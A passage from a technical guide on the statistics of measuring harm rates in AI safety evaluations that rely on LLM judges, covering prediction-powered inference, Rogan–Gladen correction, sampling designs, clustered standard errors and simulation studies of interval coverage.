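This is the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/J, which is 1.15 in the example, where the optimal weight is 0.36. The variance is a parabola in the weight, with its minimum at the optimal weight. Since the optimal weight is at most 1 and 1/J is at least 1, Rogan–Gladen's variance is never lower than that of untuned PPI, which uses a weight of 1.

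When the judge is weak, Rogan–Gladen intervals are much wider than those from tuned PPI. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, they were roughly ten times as wide.

### Which differences each method tolerates

The large weight is needed when the human-read transcripts come from an older test with a different harm rate but the same judge error rates. The flag rates of the two tests then differ by J times the difference in harm rates, so only a weight of 1/J recovers the full difference. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that PPI++ has to use this weight if it borrows its human labels from another model, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

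Rogan–Gladen therefore requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets of transcripts. Untuned PPI requires the same mean error, which is the share of transcripts that are false alarms minus the share that are missed cases. When the harm rate changes, the mean error generally changes too, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Suppose evaluators have human labels from a test with hard prompts, where 20% of the transcripts are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% there, so its mean error is 0.4 percentage points. They want the harm rate for ordinary prompts, which is 2%. The sensitivity stays at 90%, and the table shows what happens with two different specificities:

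| Specificity on ordinary prompts | Judge's flag rate | Untuned PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.0% | 4.74% | 4.34% | 2.00% |
| 99.4% | 2.39% | 1.99% | −0.70% |

In the first row, the error rates are stable, so Rogan–Gladen is right and PPI gives more than twice the true rate. In the second row, the judge raises fewer false alarms because ordinary prompts produce fewer borderline answers. The mean error happens to be about the same as before, so PPI is right and Rogan–Gladen gives an impossible value. Tuned PPI fails in both rows, with estimates of about 7% and 5%, because it requires the average of y − λz to be the same in both tests.

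PPI succeeds in the second row only by coincidence, which nobody should rely on. Stable error rates are a more natural assumption, but a judge can easily make more mistakes on some kinds of transcript than on others (the audits of AI safety judges test this). If humans read a random sample from the new test, both conditions hold, and tuned PPI is then more precise.

Evaluators are most tempted to reuse old labels when they compare models. In the earlier example of two equally safe models, the judge's specificity was 97% for one and 95% for the other, and the flag rates differed by 1.96 points. Correcting both flag rates with the first model's error rates divides this false difference by J = 0.87, which increases it to 2.25 points. A lower J would increase it further.

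Fiedler found a much larger failure on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower when Mistral Large was the judge. Correcting with shared error rates gave a difference of −33.0 points (95% interval −49.3 to −19.4).

### Bounds on the judge's errors

Evaluators may be willing to assume that a judge is at least reasonably good without claiming to know its exact error rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what follows if the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity is at least b:

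(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

With a flag rate of 4.74%, a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 97%, the harm rate lies between 1.8% and 5.3%. The lower end corresponds to a judge that catches every harmful transcript and has 97% specificity, and the upper end to one that never raises a false alarm and has 90% sensitivity. Judging more transcripts doesn't narrow this range, because it comes from not knowing the error rates.

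Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the harm rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together by maximum likelihood, but restrict each error rate to a limited range. They compute these ranges from the human-read sample, so the method still needs reference labels. Each range contains the true value with 75% probability under a uniform prior.

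For the sample with 6 harmful transcripts, the ranges are about 57% to 91% for the sensitivity and 1.9% to 3.7% for the false-alarm rate. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives 86% and 3.2%, which are inside these ranges, so the constraints have no effect. The estimated harm rate is 1.81%, the same as with tuned PPI. In other samples the constraints change the estimate. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by more than 30% when human labels were scarce.

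The theory covers a simpler case, in which the analyst fixes both error rates at assumed values. The standard error in the running example falls to 0.23 percentage points if those values are right, but wrong values cause a bias that remains however large the sample is. By Shen and colleagues' formula, assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 3% lowers the estimated harm rate by about one percentage point, which is half the true rate. An error of one percentage point in the sensitivity changes the estimate by only 0.02 points. Their theorems don't cover error-rate ranges estimated from the same human labels that enter the likelihood.

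### Inference without reference labels

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that, without further assumptions, evaluators cannot learn the error rates from disagreements among the judges. Any pattern of votes, from any number of judges, is compatible with every harm rate from 0% to 100%, because the votes might have the same distribution on harmful and harmless transcripts. A 95% interval for the harm rate that is valid in all these cases would have to run from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of studies.

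Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, additionally assume conditional independence, meaning that one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's among harmful transcripts, and also among harmless ones. The judges can have different and unknown error rates.

Three judges are then enough. They can produce eight patterns of votes, and because the shares of the patterns add up to 1, the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the harm rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Egami and Shin rely on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977, but a short calculation shows how the harm rate emerges. Under conditional independence, two judges' votes are related only through the truth, so their covariance is

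c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) × J₁J₂

Let t be the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own flag rates. It equals θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) × J₁J₂J₃. The judges' accuracies cancel in the ratio

t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ))

The left side uses only judge labels. For three judges like the one in the running example, it equals 47, which corresponds to a harm rate of either 2% or 98%. To choose between these rates, the analyst has to assume that at least one particular judge flags harmful transcripts more often than harmless ones.

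Egami and Shin weaken the independence assumption by allowing errors to be related through recorded features of the text, such as its length or difficulty. They estimate the error rates as functions of these features and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each individual label:

M_j = (z_j − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Given the features, the average of M_j equals the true label. For three judges, the combined value is M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃, which has the same average and makes small errors in the estimated error rates cancel to first order. If those errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of transcripts the judges have labelled, the final estimate has root-n error and is approximately normal. People don't have to read any of the transcripts.

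In a simulation that satisfied the assumption, nominal 95% intervals had 94.8% coverage with three judges. Egami and Shin also reanalysed 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, using labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4. Coverage there was 86.2%, compared with 98.1% for a method that used 500 human labels.

### Shared blind spots

The assumption fails if the judges make the same mistakes for a reason that the recorded features don't capture. Suppose that 2% of all transcripts are harmful and another 2% are frank but harmless advice about drugs. Each judge independently flags 90% of each kind and 1.2% of everything else. Each still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, but the method estimates a harm rate of 4%, because the judges flag both kinds at the same rate and it counts both as harmful. Similarly, if all the judges overlook some kind of harm, the method counts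 it as harmless.

With three judges, there are as many unknowns as independent numbers, so the problem generally can't be detected from the data. Four judges give 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, which makes a test possible. But the example would pass that test with any number of judges, because the votes perfectly fit a model with two groups of items and independent votes within each group.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give several reasons to expect shared errors. Language models learn from overlapping texts, synthetic data and each other's outputs, and they go through similar alignment procedures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found shared errors in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where they asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose between pairs of responses from a safety dataset. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.60, so by the usual formula for correlated votes,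 the three together provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. On a general test set, errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider.

Controlling for item difficulty may not reduce the correlation between judges much. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each item's difficulty for weaker models in the safety dataset, the average correlation among six leading judges fell only from 0.42 to 0.38. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families supplied about 2.2 independent votes on a language-inference task. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The standard Dawid–Skene method, which assumes conditional independence, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. These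 tasks differ from labelling a transcript as harmful, so the exact correlations may not apply there.

Egami and Shin recommend collecting some human labels when independence is in serious doubt. If humans label a random sample, the panel's combined estimate can replace the judge's output in PPI, and shared errors then reduce only the precision.

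## Theory: how the human-read sample must be drawn

The corrections described so far need reference labels from a random sample, but transcripts don't all need the same chance of being selected. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) requires that evaluators know each transcript's probability of selection and that this probability be greater than zero.

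### Weighting by the probability of selection

Suppose that the evaluators in the running example now draw the human-read sample from the judged pool of 10,000, so every transcript has a judge label z_i and some also have a reference label y_i. Let π_i be the probability that they select transcript i, and let s_i be 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. The weighted correction is

estimated rate = average over all N transcripts of [z_i + (s_i/π_i)(y_i − z_i)]

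This is the difference estimator from survey sampling, divided by N, and the bracket's average over repeated draws is y_i. The ratio is undefined if π_i is zero, and the evaluators can't calculate it if they don't know π_i.

In design-based supervised learning, Egami and colleagues use the bracket as a new outcome for each transcript. They replace z_i with a prediction of y_i from the judge label and other recorded features, then use the resulting "pseudo-outcomes" in an ordinary regression, for instance of harm on conversation length. Individual pseudo-outcomes can look absurd. If a transcript has a 2% chance of selection, the prediction is 0 and the readers find it harmful, its pseudo-outcome is 1/0.02 = 50, because the transcript represents 50 similar ones, most of which nobody read.

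The regression coefficients are consistent and approximately normal in large samples, however poor the predictions are. Like Byun and colleagues, Egami and colleagues state the convergence rate in terms of the total number of documents, but precision depends mainly on the number that people read.

Knowing the probabilities also protects against dependence between the judge's errors. Shirota (2026) notes in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* that the weighted correction is unbiased for a fixed population, whatever the form of that dependence. Corrections that don't use the true probabilities can leave a bias that the standard error doesn't include.

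The actual probabilities of being read may differ from the planned ones. Suppose the sample of 400 contains 8 harmful transcripts, and readers give up on 4 of them because they are long and confusing. The harm rate among the completed readings is 4/396, or about 1%, instead of 2%. Weighting by the planned probabilities doesn't fix this, because harmful transcripts were less likely to be read to the end. Song and colleagues find that such missing labels bias every method they compare, including using human labels alone.

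The judged pool may need weights too. If evaluators filled half of it with cybersecurity prompts, which are rare in real traffic, its average judge label doesn't describe that traffic. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, weight both the large file and the labelled sample to represent the same population.

### Reading only the flagged transcripts

If the evaluators read only the transcripts the judge flagged, π_i is zero for every transcript it passed. Suppose they read all 474 flagged transcripts in the pool and find 180 harmful ones. They have no reference labels for the other 9,526, so the pool's harm rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if the judge missed nothing, to 97.1%, if everything it passed was harmful.

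The upper figure is implausible, but we can reject it only by relying on prior opinion about the judge. Judging another million transcripts and reading every flagged one would not narrow the gap. The judge's sensitivity is also unknown because it depends on the number of missed cases.

Reading some of the passed transcripts reduces uncertainty about missed harm quickly at first. If people read 300 chosen at random and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the passed transcripts are harmful. That still allows for up to about 95 missed cases, more than half as many as the judge caught.

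### Sampling by judge label

Evaluators can still concentrate on the flagged transcripts if they also sample the others. They divide the pool into two strata, flagged and passed, and draw a random sample from each. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased if each human-read transcript in stratum k gets the weight N_k/n_k, the number of transcripts in the stratum divided by the number read. The strata may depend on the AI labels but not on the reference labels.

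With a yes/no judge label, the estimate is again the weighted average of two harm rates from post-stratification, except that the evaluators now choose how many transcripts to read in each stratum. For the running example, the theoretical standard errors are:

| Flagged transcripts read | Passed transcripts read | Weight of each flagged one | Weight of each passed one | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
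| 19 | 381 | 25 | 25 | 0.58 |
| 138 | 262 | 3.4 | 36 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 200 | 2.4 | 48 | 0.36 |
| 380 | 20 | 1.2 | 476 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0 | 1.2 | none | no valid estimate |

The first row divides the readings in the same proportions as the pool and is about as precise as tuned PPI. The second row is the best division of 400 readings. It follows Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule, which allocates readings to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. This division is as precise as reading about 1,670 transcripts chosen with equal probability. The limit of 596 from Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply because the theorem assumes a simple random sample.

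Mozer and colleagues also show when stratifying helps. With the same share of readings in every stratum, the gain depends on how much the judge's average error differs between strata. Unequal shares can add to the gain if evaluators read more where the errors vary more. (The measured gains belong with the tests on human-labelled data.)

These standard errors make the method look more reliable than it is when harm is rare. Only 0.2% of passed transcripts are harmful, so a sample of 262 contains none about 58% of the time. The estimated standard error then includes no uncertainty about missed harms, although the true share among passed transcripts could be as high as 1.1%. A single harmful transcript in the sample would add 0.36 percentage points to the estimate. Evaluators would do better to report an exact upper limit on the harmful share of passed transcripts than to rely on the normal approximation.

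A judge that reports its confidence allows a finer division of the transcripts. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) collects more labels where a model is uncertain and still obtains valid intervals. The danger is that the judge may be confident and wrong. If a passed transcript with a 0.1% chance of selection is drawn, it gets a weight of 1,000, and if it turns out to be harmful, it adds 10 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. Setting a minimum selection probability for every transcript limits this effect.

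The simplest way to use individual probabilities is to toss a weighted coin for each transcript, but then the number of readings is random. If the expected number is 400, the actual number can easily be 20 higher or lower. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, Skalnes and Oberst (2026) adjust the coins so that each transcript keeps its intended probability, then in effect repeat the tosses until the sample has exactly the planned size. They prove that this never increases the large-sample variance. They also warn that equal probabilities can work better than either method if the unequal ones come from a very bad predictor.

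### Comparing two models

A sample that is adequate for one harm rate can be inadequate for a comparison. Suppose evaluators test models A and B, combine the human-read transcripts from both, and use them to calculate one average judge error. Let d_A and d_B be the judge's true average errors on the two models, and let d be the pooled average that the evaluators subtract from both flag rates. Mozer derives the consequence, here with the sign of the errors reversed:

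expected difference = (θ_A + d_A − d) − (θ_B + d_B − d) = (θ_A − θ_B) + (d_A − d_B)

The pooled correction d cancels, so the bias is the difference between the average errors, the same as it would be without any correction.

In the earlier example of two equally safe models, the judge's specificity was 97% for A and 95% for B, and it overstated their harm rates by an average of 2.74 and 4.70 points. If humans read equal numbers of transcripts from each model, the pooled correction is 3.72 points. Subtracting it gives estimated harm rates of 1.02% for A and 2.98% for B, although both true rates are 2%. Reading 40,000 transcripts instead of 400 would make the estimated correction more precise but leave the false difference of 1.96 points unchanged.

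Mozer adds that filling in judge labels where reference labels are missing gives an even larger bias than the pooled correction, but that doesn't follow from the derivation. If people read the same share f of each model's transcripts, the formula gives a bias (1 − f) times that of the pooled correction, which is slightly smaller.

The problem remains even when error rates are equal. If the two prompt types have true harm rates of 2% and 10%, as in the earlier example, the pooled correction gives a difference of 6.96 points instead of 8.

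Evaluators can fix this by computing a separate correction for each model from human-read transcripts of that model. The same applies to attack types, languages or any other groups they want to compare. Each correction is unbiased for its own group, so the estimated difference between groups is unbiased too.

This remedy requires people to read many more transcripts. If the evaluators divide 400 readings equally between the two models and use tuned PPI with 10,000 judged transcripts for each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.3 points, which is too wide to distinguish a harm rate of 2% from one of 4%. To estimate the difference as precisely as the single rate in the running example, people would have to read about 870 transcripts from each model, more than four times the original 400 readings.

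If both models answered the same prompts, people can read both responses to each selected prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference prompt by prompt. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' outcomes, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Pairing doesn't remove the need for separate corrections.

### Several transcripts from one prompt

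Evaluators often generate several responses to each prompt or give an agent several tasks in one session. Transcripts from the same prompt or session form a cluster and tend to have similar outcomes, so ten from one cluster contain less information than ten from different clusters.

With k transcripts per cluster, the variance of an average is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor that the survey statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect:

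design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if transcripts in a cluster are no more alike than others and 1 if they always have the same outcome. The table applies the formula to 400 human-read transcripts, 10 from each of 40 prompts, with a harm rate of 2%:

| Correlation within a prompt | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent transcripts | Standard error, human labels alone (points) |
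|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 0.70 |
| 0.022 | 1.2 | 334 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 73 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 40 | 2.21 |

The value of 0.022 comes from *RefusalBench* (2026), which measured how often models refuse biology prompts. It may be too low for repeated responses from a single model, because the benchmark pooled several models and some refuse much more readily than others.

Miller gives a standard error that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. It adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

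clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)

If transcripts in a cluster tend to err in the same direction, their deviations add up and the standard error rises. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

Each cluster must include everything that shares a source. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them, which reduces 195 prompt identifiers in one test to 75 distinct prompts. There must also be many clusters, because clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the standard minimum, so the 40 prompts in the table are too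 few.

Prediction-powered intervals have the same weakness. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* tests them on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts, using them to estimate how often the prime minister is on screen. The correlation within a broadcast was 0.71 for the true outcome and 0.50 for the face-recognition system's errors. Nominal 95% intervals from ordinary PPI++ covered the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. Cluster-robust intervals covered it 93% to 95% of the time in all but one setting. Their coverage was 88% when people labelled only about 5% of the broadcasts, each in full.

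In the same experiment, with 5% of the frames labelled, putting all the labels into complete broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading them across broadcasts. Evaluators who can read 400 responses should likewise prefer one response to each of 400 prompts over ten responses to each of 40. These formulas assume that the selection probabilities don't depend on the predictions, so they can't be used when the sample is stratified on the judge label. Evaluators who stratify that way need a standard error that handles both the weights and the clusters.

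### A fixed test set or a wider population

Whether the prompts count as a source of random error depends on whether the estimand is the rate for the fixed test set or for similar prompts in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. For P prompts with K responses each, the variance for the wider population has two parts:

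variance = (variance between prompts)/P + (average variance within a prompt)/(P × K)

For the fixed test set, only the second part counts, because the prompts would be the same in every repetition. With 40 prompts, 10 responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 points for those 40 prompts and 1.64 points for the wider population. Collecting more responses per prompt moves the standard error for the 40 prompts toward zero, but can't reduce the one for the wider population below about 1.57 points.

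Evaluators can therefore overstate or understate the standard error. NIST's *New Report* notes that the ordinary standard error, computed from one average score per question, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Treating all 400 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.70 points, which is too large for the fixed set and much too small for the wider population.

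Miller's formulas treat the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". Safety researchers, however, usually write or select prompts because they expect them to cause trouble. When prompts are chosen this way, it is unclear which wider population the confidence interval describes. A claim about only the fixed set of prompts does not require the assumption of random draws.

When the human-read and AI-judged transcripts come from different populations, evaluators must also specify which population they want to estimate results for. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) give separate estimators for the labelled population, the unlabelled population and the two combined in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. They assume that the populations differ only in their mix of cases. For a safety test, this means that transcripts with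 the same recorded features must be equally likely to be harmful in both populations.

### Tuning the judge on the human-read sample

Double-dipping, or tuning the judge on the same transcripts used to measure its errors, can cause a large bias. Suppose evaluators try 20 versions of the judge's instructions, all with a true average error of 2.74 points, and keep the one with the smallest average error on the 400 human-read transcripts. Each measured error has a standard error of about 0.87 points. If the 20 measurements were independent, the smallest would be about 1.1 points on average. Untuned PPI would then subtract 1.1 instead of 2.74 and estimate a harm rate of about 3.6% instead of 2%. The versions all judge the same transcripts, so their measured errors are correlated and the real bias would be smaller, but the standard error would not account for it.

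One solution is to tune the judge on 100 transcripts and measure its errors on the other 300. Cross-fitting avoids giving up any of the labels. In the procedure of Egami and colleagues, adapted to a judge, the evaluators would:

1. Divide all 10,000 transcripts at random into five groups, each with about 80 human-read ones.
2. For each group, tune a judge on the human-read transcripts in the other four.
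3. Use that judge to label the whole group, and correct its labels with the group's own reference labels.
4. Average the corrected values over all five groups.

Each judge is then corrected only with labels that were not used to tune it. All responses to a prompt should go into the same group, or the judge will have seen near-copies of the cases used to test it. The procedure also has to be automatic, because a person who rewrites the instructions five times will remember the transcripts from previous rounds. Egami and colleagues left the effects of such prompt tuning to future work.

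### Changes during the evaluation

The correction can be wrong if the provider updates the judge after it labels the human-read sample but before it labels the rest of the pool. Suppose the judge's specificity is 97% for the sample and 95% for the rest. The flag rate in the pool is then 6.70%, and subtracting the old average error of 2.74 points gives a harm rate of 3.96%, almost twice the true rate. The reference labels are still valid, so the evaluators only need to run the new version on the human-read transcripts and recalculate the correction. If each version labelled part of the pool and the old one is no longer available, they can correct each part separately.

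Evaluators may also want to change the selection probabilities as reference labels arrive, for example to read more transcripts of a kind that has just proved harmful. The weighted correction remains unbiased if they fix and record each probability before the draw it applies to. But the selections are no longer independent, so the usual standard errors need a separate justification. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* explicitly excludes this kind of sampling.

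Automated attacks create a different dependence, because the attacker often writes new prompts by varying those the judge has already flagged. In the running example, 62% of the judge's flags are false alarms, so the search may collect prompts that fool the judge instead of prompts that cause harm. Error rates from an ordinary test would not apply to such a collection. People can still estimate the harmful share of the finished collection by reading a random sample of it, drawn with known probabilities. That estimate applies only to this search, because a different judge would have led the attacker to other prompts.

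## Simulations: do the intervals cover the truth

Most of the guarantees so far are for large samples, and an evaluator can't tell from the theorems whether 400 human-read transcripts are enough. A researcher can check this by simulation, but the answer holds only for populations similar to the one simulated. The researcher picks the true value, then repeatedly generates data and calculates a 95% interval, and counts how often the interval contains the true value.

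The count also has random error. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 1 percentage point with 500 repetitions and 0.2 points with 10,000. A result of 93.5% from 500 repetitions is therefore consistent with 95% coverage.

### Regression adjustment with a curved outcome

Lin tested the theory of separate slopes on 1,000 invented subjects with a covariate between −4 and 4. Under treatment A, the average outcome stays near zero for negative covariate values and then climbs steeply to 15.5. Under treatment B it falls to −11.8 instead. The best straight lines, with slopes of 1.06 and −0.73, fit both curves badly. For each of five group sizes, Lin repeated the random assignment 40,000 times and recorded how much the estimated effect varied:

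| Standard deviation of the estimate | 75% in group A | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.142 |
| Common slope | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| Separate slopes | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| Common slope, more weight on the smaller group | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.099 |

All these values are within 0.001 of the large-sample predictions. The largest bias is 0.006, which is small compared with the standard deviations. With 75% of subjects in group A, adjusting with a common slope more than triples the variance, which loses as much precision as discarding 70% of the subjects. Adjusting with separate slopes is more precise than not adjusting, except at the 60% split, where the adjustments to the two groups almost cancel.

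This simulation measures precision, not coverage. Lin tested coverage using the first-year grades of 157 male students from a Canadian experiment, in which 58 had been offered financial incentives and 99 had not. Lin assumed that the offer had no effect and reassigned the students at random 250,000 times. Thirteen methods of calculating a 95% interval, with and without adjustment, covered the true effect of zero between 94.4% and 95.1% of the time. Adjustment with separate slopes made the sandwich intervals about 8% narrower.

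A constant effect is a demanding test of coverage, because the sandwich standard error is usually too large when effects vary. But grades are an easy outcome, because they lie on a four-point scale and no single student can change the average much. In a safety evaluation with eight harmful transcripts, by contrast, each one contributes an eighth of the estimated rate.

### Generated records with real totals

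Keret and Shojaie tested their estimator with 19 covariates in two settings. In Setting A, the covariates are correlated and lie between 0 and 1. Setting B mixes normal covariates with exponential ones, which occasionally take large values. The outcomes come from a logistic or Poisson model that the analyst specifies correctly, so the simulations test the effects of the generator and the sample size, but not the effect of a misspecified outcome model.

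In each of 500 repetitions, they drew 200 or 500 real records, trained a generator and produced the same number of artificial records. The generators were Synthpop and ADS-GAN, a generative adversarial network. The table shows one coefficient from each combination, with ADS-GAN and 500 records. The naive estimate treats the artificial records, including their outcomes, as real.

| Model and setting | True value | Average, real data | Average, naive | Average, corrected | Coverage, real data | Coverage, corrected |
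|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, A | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Logistic, B | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Poisson, A | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| Poisson, B | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The corrected estimates are almost as good as those from the real data. Keret and Shojaie don't report coverage for the naive estimate, but we can roughly calculate it from the estimate's average and spread. In the Poisson model of Setting A, the naive estimate averages 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.235, so even an interval with the correct standard error would contain the true value of 0.9 only about 18% of the time.

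They conclude that the corrected intervals achieve nominal coverage, which is fair for most coefficients. But the 90.8% in the last row is about four standard errors below 95%, too large a gap to be simulation error. Coverage for the same coefficient was 92.0% with 200 records. This coefficient belongs to one of the exponential covariates in the Poisson model of Setting B, where the method's key assumption appears to fail.

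The method assumes that the generator's bias shrinks like 1/√n and is approximately normal. To check this, Keret and Shojaie trained Synthpop on samples of 200 to 20,000 records, generated 500,000 records from each trained generator and calculated the bias. If the assumption holds, the mean squared bias multiplied by n should be stable as n grows. This product was stable for the Poisson model in Setting A and the logistic model in Setting B. For the exponential covariates of the Poisson model in Setting B, it first fell and then rose, and the bias was still not normal at 20,000 records.

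The estimates in that setting remained good at 200 and 500 records, which the authors take as a sign of robustness. But a scaled error that rises with n causes problems in large samples, and they didn't measure coverage in large samples for Setting B. They also didn't check the assumption for ADS-GAN, because training it hundreds of times would have taken too much computing power.

The runs with 20,000 real records used Synthpop and the Poisson model in Setting A. Here are the results for the coefficient of 0.9:

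| Generated records | Standard error, naive | Standard error, corrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.287 | 0.047 | 95.0% |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.036 | 96.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.032 | 95.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 96.2% |
| 20,000 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 96.0% |

The standard error from the real data is 0.026, and the corrected estimate's standard error never falls below that, however many records the generator adds. With 500 generated records, the corrected estimate is already more precise than the naive estimate with 20,000, which still averages 0.82 instead of 0.9.

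The logistic simulations do not test rare harms. With the chosen coefficients, roughly 60% of the outcomes are 1, so even a sample of 200 has about 80 cases of the less common outcome. A human-read sample of 400 with a 2% harm rate would have about 8 harmful cases, too few to estimate 20 coefficients.

### Simulated judges

Two of the simulation studies generate a judge with fixed error rates, as in the running example. Their designs differ from it mainly in the number of harmful cases that people read:

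| | Chen and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with a judge label only | 1,800 to 1,980 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Human-read transcripts | 20, 100 or 200 at random | 100 with each reference label | 400 at random |
| Sensitivity | 60% to 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 60% to 80% | 70% | 97% |
| True rate | 10% to 90% | 0% to 100% | 2% |
| Harmful transcripts read, on average | 2 to 180 | 100 | 8 |
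| Missed harms among them, on average | 0.4 to 72 | 10 | 0.8 |

Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions of each combination and calculated 90% intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, intervals from the uncorrected judge rate covered the truth far too rarely, except near a true rate of 50%, where false alarms and missed cases cancel. Coverage stayed close to 90% for tuned PPI, untuned PPI and maximum likelihood. Rogan–Gladen's coverage often exceeded 90%, especially with few human labels and a poor judge, because its intervals were very wide, at 3 to 15 times the width of those from tuned PPI. Tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from untuned PPI.

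The hardest case in this design is a 10% harm rate with 20 human labels. Good coverage there depends on very wide intervals. Chen and colleagues calculate the intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps the limits between 0% and 100%. If 2 of 20 transcripts are harmful, the human labels alone give a 90% interval from about 3% to 27%. At a 10% harm rate, about 12% of samples of 20 contain no harmful transcript. The log-odds of zero are undefined, so an evaluator needs a separate rule for those samples.

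Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21, because this judge's errors cancel only when the true rate is 75%. The Rogan–Gladen interval, which adds imaginary verdicts to the data, had close to 95% coverage at every rate, including 0% and 5%.

This doesn't fully settle the question for rare harms, because the human-read set always contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases. At a 2% harm rate, people would have to read about 5,000 random transcripts to find 100 harmful ones. The interval is also too wide to be much use at low rates. At a true rate of 5%, the variance formula gives a standard error of 7.7 percentage points.

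Chen and colleagues also simulated a misspecified linear working model. A judge gives each of 2,000 responses a score of 1, 2 or 3, and people measure the true quality of 5%, 10% or 20% of them on a continuous scale. The average quality is 1 for responses scored 1 and 2 for those scored 2. For responses scored 3, the average ranges from 3, where a straight line fits perfectly, to 9, where the line fits badly.

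In 500 repetitions, the corrected intervals kept roughly their nominal 90% coverage however badly the line fitted, but a worse fit made them wider. When the third average is 9 and people measure 5% of the responses, the variance formulas imply that intervals from the straight line are about 1.5 times as wide as those from a separate average for each score.

Comparisons between models are less reliable if evaluators apply the same correction to both. Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 percentage points, with a judge whose sensitivity equals its specificity. In one set of runs, the judge's Youden's J was 0.05 higher for the second model. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates covered the true difference too rarely, even when the judge was moderately good. In another set, J was 0.3 for the first model and rose to 0.6 for the second. At 0.6, the shared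 correction had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected judge labels. Tuned PPI with separate human labels for each model kept coverage near 95% in both sets.

The bias formula in Fiedler's appendix suggests that rare harms would make the problem worse. When sensitivity equals specificity, the bias from borrowed error rates is

(J for this model − borrowed J) × (θ − 0.5) / borrowed J

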